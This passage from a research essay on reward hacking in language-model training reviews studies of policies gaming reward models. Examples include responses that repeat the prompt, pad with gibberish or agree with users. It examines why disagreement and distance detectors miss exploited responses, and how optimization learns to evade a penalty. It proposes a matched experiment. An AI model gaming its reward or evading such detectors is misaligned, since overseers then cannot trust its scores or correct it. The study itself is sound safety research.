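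Language models that read the responses seem to do far better. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the best three of six detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that they rated a random hacked response as more suspicious than a random benign one 96% of the time. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.82 and flagged 35% of benign responses at the standard threshold. The figures pool responses from several sources, so a detector can score higher by telling the sources apart. They also measure how well detectors identify responses labelled as hacks, not how large a particular reward model's error is. Still, they suggest that the text of many responses that exploit a reward model contains clear evidence that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect.

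### When distance and uncertainty come apart

Sahoo and colleagues report that reward models can disagree more about responses closer to their training data. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They set the coefficient that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then optimized each copy against the average score of three reward models. From the least to the most conservative copy, responses' average distance from the centre of the training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

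This evidence is too weak to show that some of the damage falls in the top left of the two-by-two table, among responses that are near the data but uncertain. Three settings have six possible orders, and two of those give a perfect rank correlation, one rising and one falling. A perfect correlation therefore has a two-sided p-value of 1/3, but Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05.

The measure of damage is worse. It divides the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their own starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up only the positive gaps. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by this definition means accuracy was improving more than the proxy reward. Sahoo and colleagues instead read a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance.

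Dividing by the starting value can also inflate the result when a policy starts near zero. If the first batch contained no correct answers, the formula would divide by about 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The least conservative policy's gap did reach minus 3 million. That policy may have received the lowest damage figure partly because its accuracy rose from about zero.

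The distances and the disagreement figures also seem to come from different responses. The published algorithm measures the distances before training against the reward models, while the disagreement figures summarize that training. These problems add to the mismatch between chat data and maths problems, and to the contradiction between the causal diagram and the measured distances.

Distance from the centre of the preference data is a poor measure of coverage. If half the data were poems and half were code, the centre would lie between them, where there might be no data.

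Paplhám and colleagues give much firmer evidence that unfamiliarity and error can be only weakly related, though for image models. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each detected unfamiliar images, and separately by how well each found the predictions that fell furthest short of the best possible ones. On 10,000 pictures with about 50 human labels each, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images and at 0.04 when they were very different. On apparent-age data the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the relationship isn't this weak on every dataset.

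The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs only compares how common an input is in the new material with how common it was in training. Its result doesn't depend on whether the reward model scores the input correctly. Suppose one training comparison in a thousand concerns medieval cooking. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the subject stays just as rare, but the reward model has a hundred times as many examples to learn from. A method that excels at spotting unfamiliar text may therefore be no use for finding wrong scores.

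### What a search for disagreement can find

Disagreement between reward models looks much more useful in adversarial training, where researchers search for a reward model's mistakes to train on. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write text that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low. They attacked three public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges found the text worse than an ordinary response in 79–100% of cases. Optimizing a policy against the same reward models for three times as long as was useful produced such failures in 18–24% of cases.

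One of the three reward models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others.

The search rewarded disagreement between reward models, and a filter then discarded responses without enough of it, so the results don't show that exploited responses generally cause disagreement. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 1,000 possible responses, and a second reward model overrates 700 of them too. A search like this can find only the other 300. Every response it finds will be bad and will divide the two models, but a disagreement penalty would still miss the 700 that both overrate. The search can show that many disputed responses are bad, but it can't measure what share of all bad responses the models disagree on. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge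 that their method misses responses that all the reward models overrate.

When the search looked only for disagreement between the two reward models, the responses it found usually weren't bad. In the main version, a low score from the second model counted for about ten times as much as a high score from the first. With equal weights, the share of attacks that met a strict standard for bad responses dropped from 93% to 16%. Two models' scores can differ widely even when both indicate a good response. Most of the search's success therefore came from seeking a low score from the second model, which is a more specific signal than disagreement.

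Disagreement has a correlation with quality of −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on those from the search. The gap may partly reflect how much disagreement varied within each set, since a correlation shrinks when one quantity barely varies. If quality falls by the same amount for each extra unit of disagreement in both sets, and the other causes of variation are equal, a twentyfold difference in the spread of disagreement is enough to turn −0.70 into −0.05. In that case, small disagreements are as meaningful as large ones, but other differences between responses obscure their relationship with quality.

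The results of retraining are better evidence that the search finds flaws that matter. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an attack as the loser, and retrained the reward model. Policies trained against the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. If the search had found only flaws that normal training never reaches, correcting them shouldn't have delayed overoptimization this much.

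Part of the delay may simply come from each added pair training the reward model to prefer ordinary responses to odd ones, which could discourage any departure from the SFT policy. A rival method that needs no search, and compares answers with random answers to other prompts, was also a strong baseline. It was less stable than adversarial training, so the search probably contributed something. The best gold score hardly improved, and using many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

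### Distance as cause or companion

Most studies that link distance to exploitation compare responses from early and late in training, or from before and after it. Optimization could raise both distance and error over that period without either affecting the other. The next table gives invented counts for a detector that is useless at any given point in training.

| | Exploited responses flagged | Good responses flagged |
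|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Late in training | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 |
| Both together | 43 of 70 | 37 of 130 |

Early in training, the detector flags 10% of exploited responses and 10% of good ones. Late in training, it flags 70% of each. Pooled across both stages, it flags 61% of exploited responses and only 28% of good ones, but this difference reflects only the stage of training, since a larger share of the exploited responses come from late in training.

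Good responses have to move too, because improving a policy means making good responses more common. For movement in probability, the equations from the start make the problem exact. The ideal policy under a KL penalty satisfies

log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The left side is how far a response has moved. The right side depends on the prompt and the score, but not on true quality. If the six-minute and twenty-minute answers about the egg have the same score, both become more likely by exactly the same factor. Best-of-n behaves the same way, since its selection factor n·u^(n−1) depends only on a response's rank by score.

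So in the ideal case, distance from the SFT policy in this sense can't distinguish good responses from bad ones with the same score. Real training differs from the ideal case, and a measure that uses the preference data or a network's representation could still succeed. But it has to separate good and bad responses that are equally far from the SFT policy, and a rise in its average during training doesn't show that it does. Miao's group used InfoRM to compare flagged and normal responses from one policy, which rules out training time as a confounder, but the comparison doesn't match the responses for length or score.

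Experiments that intervene on the policy are more informative about the cause. Dai and colleagues reduced overoptimization by confining the policy to tokens supported by the data, which is hard to explain if leaving the data merely accompanies overoptimization. The result isn't conclusive, because the constraint may also have prevented some other change that causes overoptimization, such as answers growing to the maximum length.

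In the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, flipped labels caused overoptimization without changing what the data covered, which is evidence against distance from the training data as the cause. Distance may still have determined where the noisy labels did the most harm.

### The main findings in the two-by-two table

Few studies have measured both distance and uncertainty on responses known to exploit the reward model, so we can only infer where most findings belong in the table.

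| Finding | Distance from the preference data | Uncertainty | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with flipped labels (Coste and colleagues) | SFT policy could write every response | Inferred from the success of penalties | Near, uncertain |
| Agreement with false beliefs (Shapira and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Near, confident |
| Responses from a search (Bukharin and colleagues) | Not measured separately | High by design | Far, uncertain |
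| U rising with the proxy–gold gap (Zhang and colleagues) | Same number as uncertainty | Measured | Far, uncertain |
| Ever longer summaries (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Longer than the labelled ones | Inferred to be low | Far, confident |
| Ensembles failing where a support constraint works (Dai and colleagues) | Measured by token | Inferred to be too low | Far, confident |

The **near and uncertain** cell contains responses that resemble the reward model's training data but are misjudged because that data is sparse or noisy. WCO and UWO can catch these errors, and more labels of the same kind should remove them.

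When a response that exploits the reward model is close to the training data and the reward model is confident about it, the out-of-distribution account is wrong and the detectors miss the response. Sycophancy is the best candidate for this case, since responses that agree with the user can be common in the data, but the studies of sycophancy didn't measure the reward models' uncertainty. Kohli's judges were sometimes unanimously wrong, but this shows only that confident errors on ordinary text exist.

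**Far and uncertain.** The off-support account and the uncertainty defences are both right about this cell, but its two findings fall here partly because of how the researchers measured distance and uncertainty. AdvPO's U measures both as a single quantity, so it could never place a response in the near-uncertain or far-confident cell. Bukharin and colleagues similarly call a response out-of-distribution because two reward models disagree about it.

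**Far and confident.** The out-of-distribution account is correct in this case, but a penalty on disagreement fails because all the reward models extend the same trend. The best evidence for this case is that optimizing against Dai and colleagues' ensembles led to overoptimization where using the support constraint did not. The ensemble members must have scored some unsupported responses highly enough to outweigh the penalty, though they could still have disagreed more than average on those responses.

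For reinforcement learning, then, the bottom row has better evidence, mainly because restricting the policy to supported text helped so much. The top row is more plausible for best-of-n with noisy labels and for biases that raters share. The two rows may explain different failures, since a gold-reward experiment has no biased raters and best-of-n only chooses among responses the SFT policy generates.

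### An experiment that could decide

The gold-reward setup already provides almost everything needed for a better test. Researchers would train a proxy on responses from the SFT policy, optimize against it with both best-of-n and PPO, and save responses at every stage. They would then label each response with its error, which is its proxy score minus its gold score. The two scores have different units and no natural zero, so they would first rescale each one, for example so that the SFT policy's responses to a given prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with a rescaled proxy score of 2 and a rescaled gold score of −0.5 would have an error of 2.5.

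Only some reward model errors should count as exploitation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up training by steering the policy away from that response. An error should therefore count as exploitation only when the reward model scores a response far too high and optimization has made that response more common.

To test each warning sign fairly, the researchers should next compute disagreement, U, Mahalanobis distance and token support for every response. They should measure distance from the preference data of the reward model that the policy exploited, using that model's representation. Most of the InfoRM plots did not use that representation.

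The crucial step is to match every exploited response with a good response to the same prompt that has nearly the same proxy score, length and change in probability since the SFT policy. The two responses then differ mainly in that the exploited one has a lower gold score. The test measures whether the warning signs can identify the worse of two responses with equally high proxy scores, which is what a penalty needs to do.

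Comparing responses to the same prompt is important because some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can correlate with quality overall just by scoring answers to those prompts higher. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 audit by Eddie Landesberg in which a judge's overall correlation with quality greatly overstated how well it could choose among four answers to the same prompt.

A useless signal would give the higher reading to the exploited response in half the pairs. With 400 independent pairs, chance alone would keep its success rate between about 45% and 55% in 95% of experiments. The results would separate the views fairly cleanly:

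| Picks out the exploited response after matching | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Distance and disagreement | Exploited responses are far from the data and uncertain |
| Distance only | The data doesn't cover them, but the reward models extrapolate alike |
| Disagreement only | Thin or noisy data causes errors on familiar responses |
| Neither | The errors are shared and familiar, or the signals are poor |

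Matching has a drawback if the SFT policy generated the preference data, because moving away from that policy is then almost the same as leaving the data. Matching on one could remove most of the variation in the other, and distance from the data would then fail the test even if the off-support account were correct.

Researchers could answer this objection by changing the training data instead of the responses. They could set aside some exploited responses and train two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only ordinary responses and the other also using labelled responses similar to those set aside. If missing coverage caused the errors, the second model should score the set-aside responses much more accurately than the first, with the largest improvement on those farthest from the ordinary responses. A gold model can label the extra responses at almost no cost. To include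 rater errors, the researchers would have to repeat the test with human labels on questions with known answers.

A signal that passes all this may still fail as a penalty, because optimization will favour whatever the signal misses. Suppose 99% of the SFT policy's responses are good and score 0, while 1% are exploited and score 3. A detector flags nine in ten of the exploited responses and no good ones, and the penalty takes 3 points off every flagged response. For the ideal policy with KL coefficient β, the result is:

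| | Share of responses that are exploited | Share of those that the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, β = 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Penalty, β = 0.5 | 29% | 2% |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 96% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.5 the penalty helps a lot, even though the detector misses nearly all the bad responses that remain. At β = 0.3 the policy has learned to produce responses from the unflagged tenth, and the benefit is almost gone. The final run should therefore put each signal inside the training objective, increase the optimization pressure in steps, and record the gold score at each step. It should also repeat the matched comparison on the new policy's responses, since we can't predict the second or third row from a detector's success against a policy that was never trained to avoid it.
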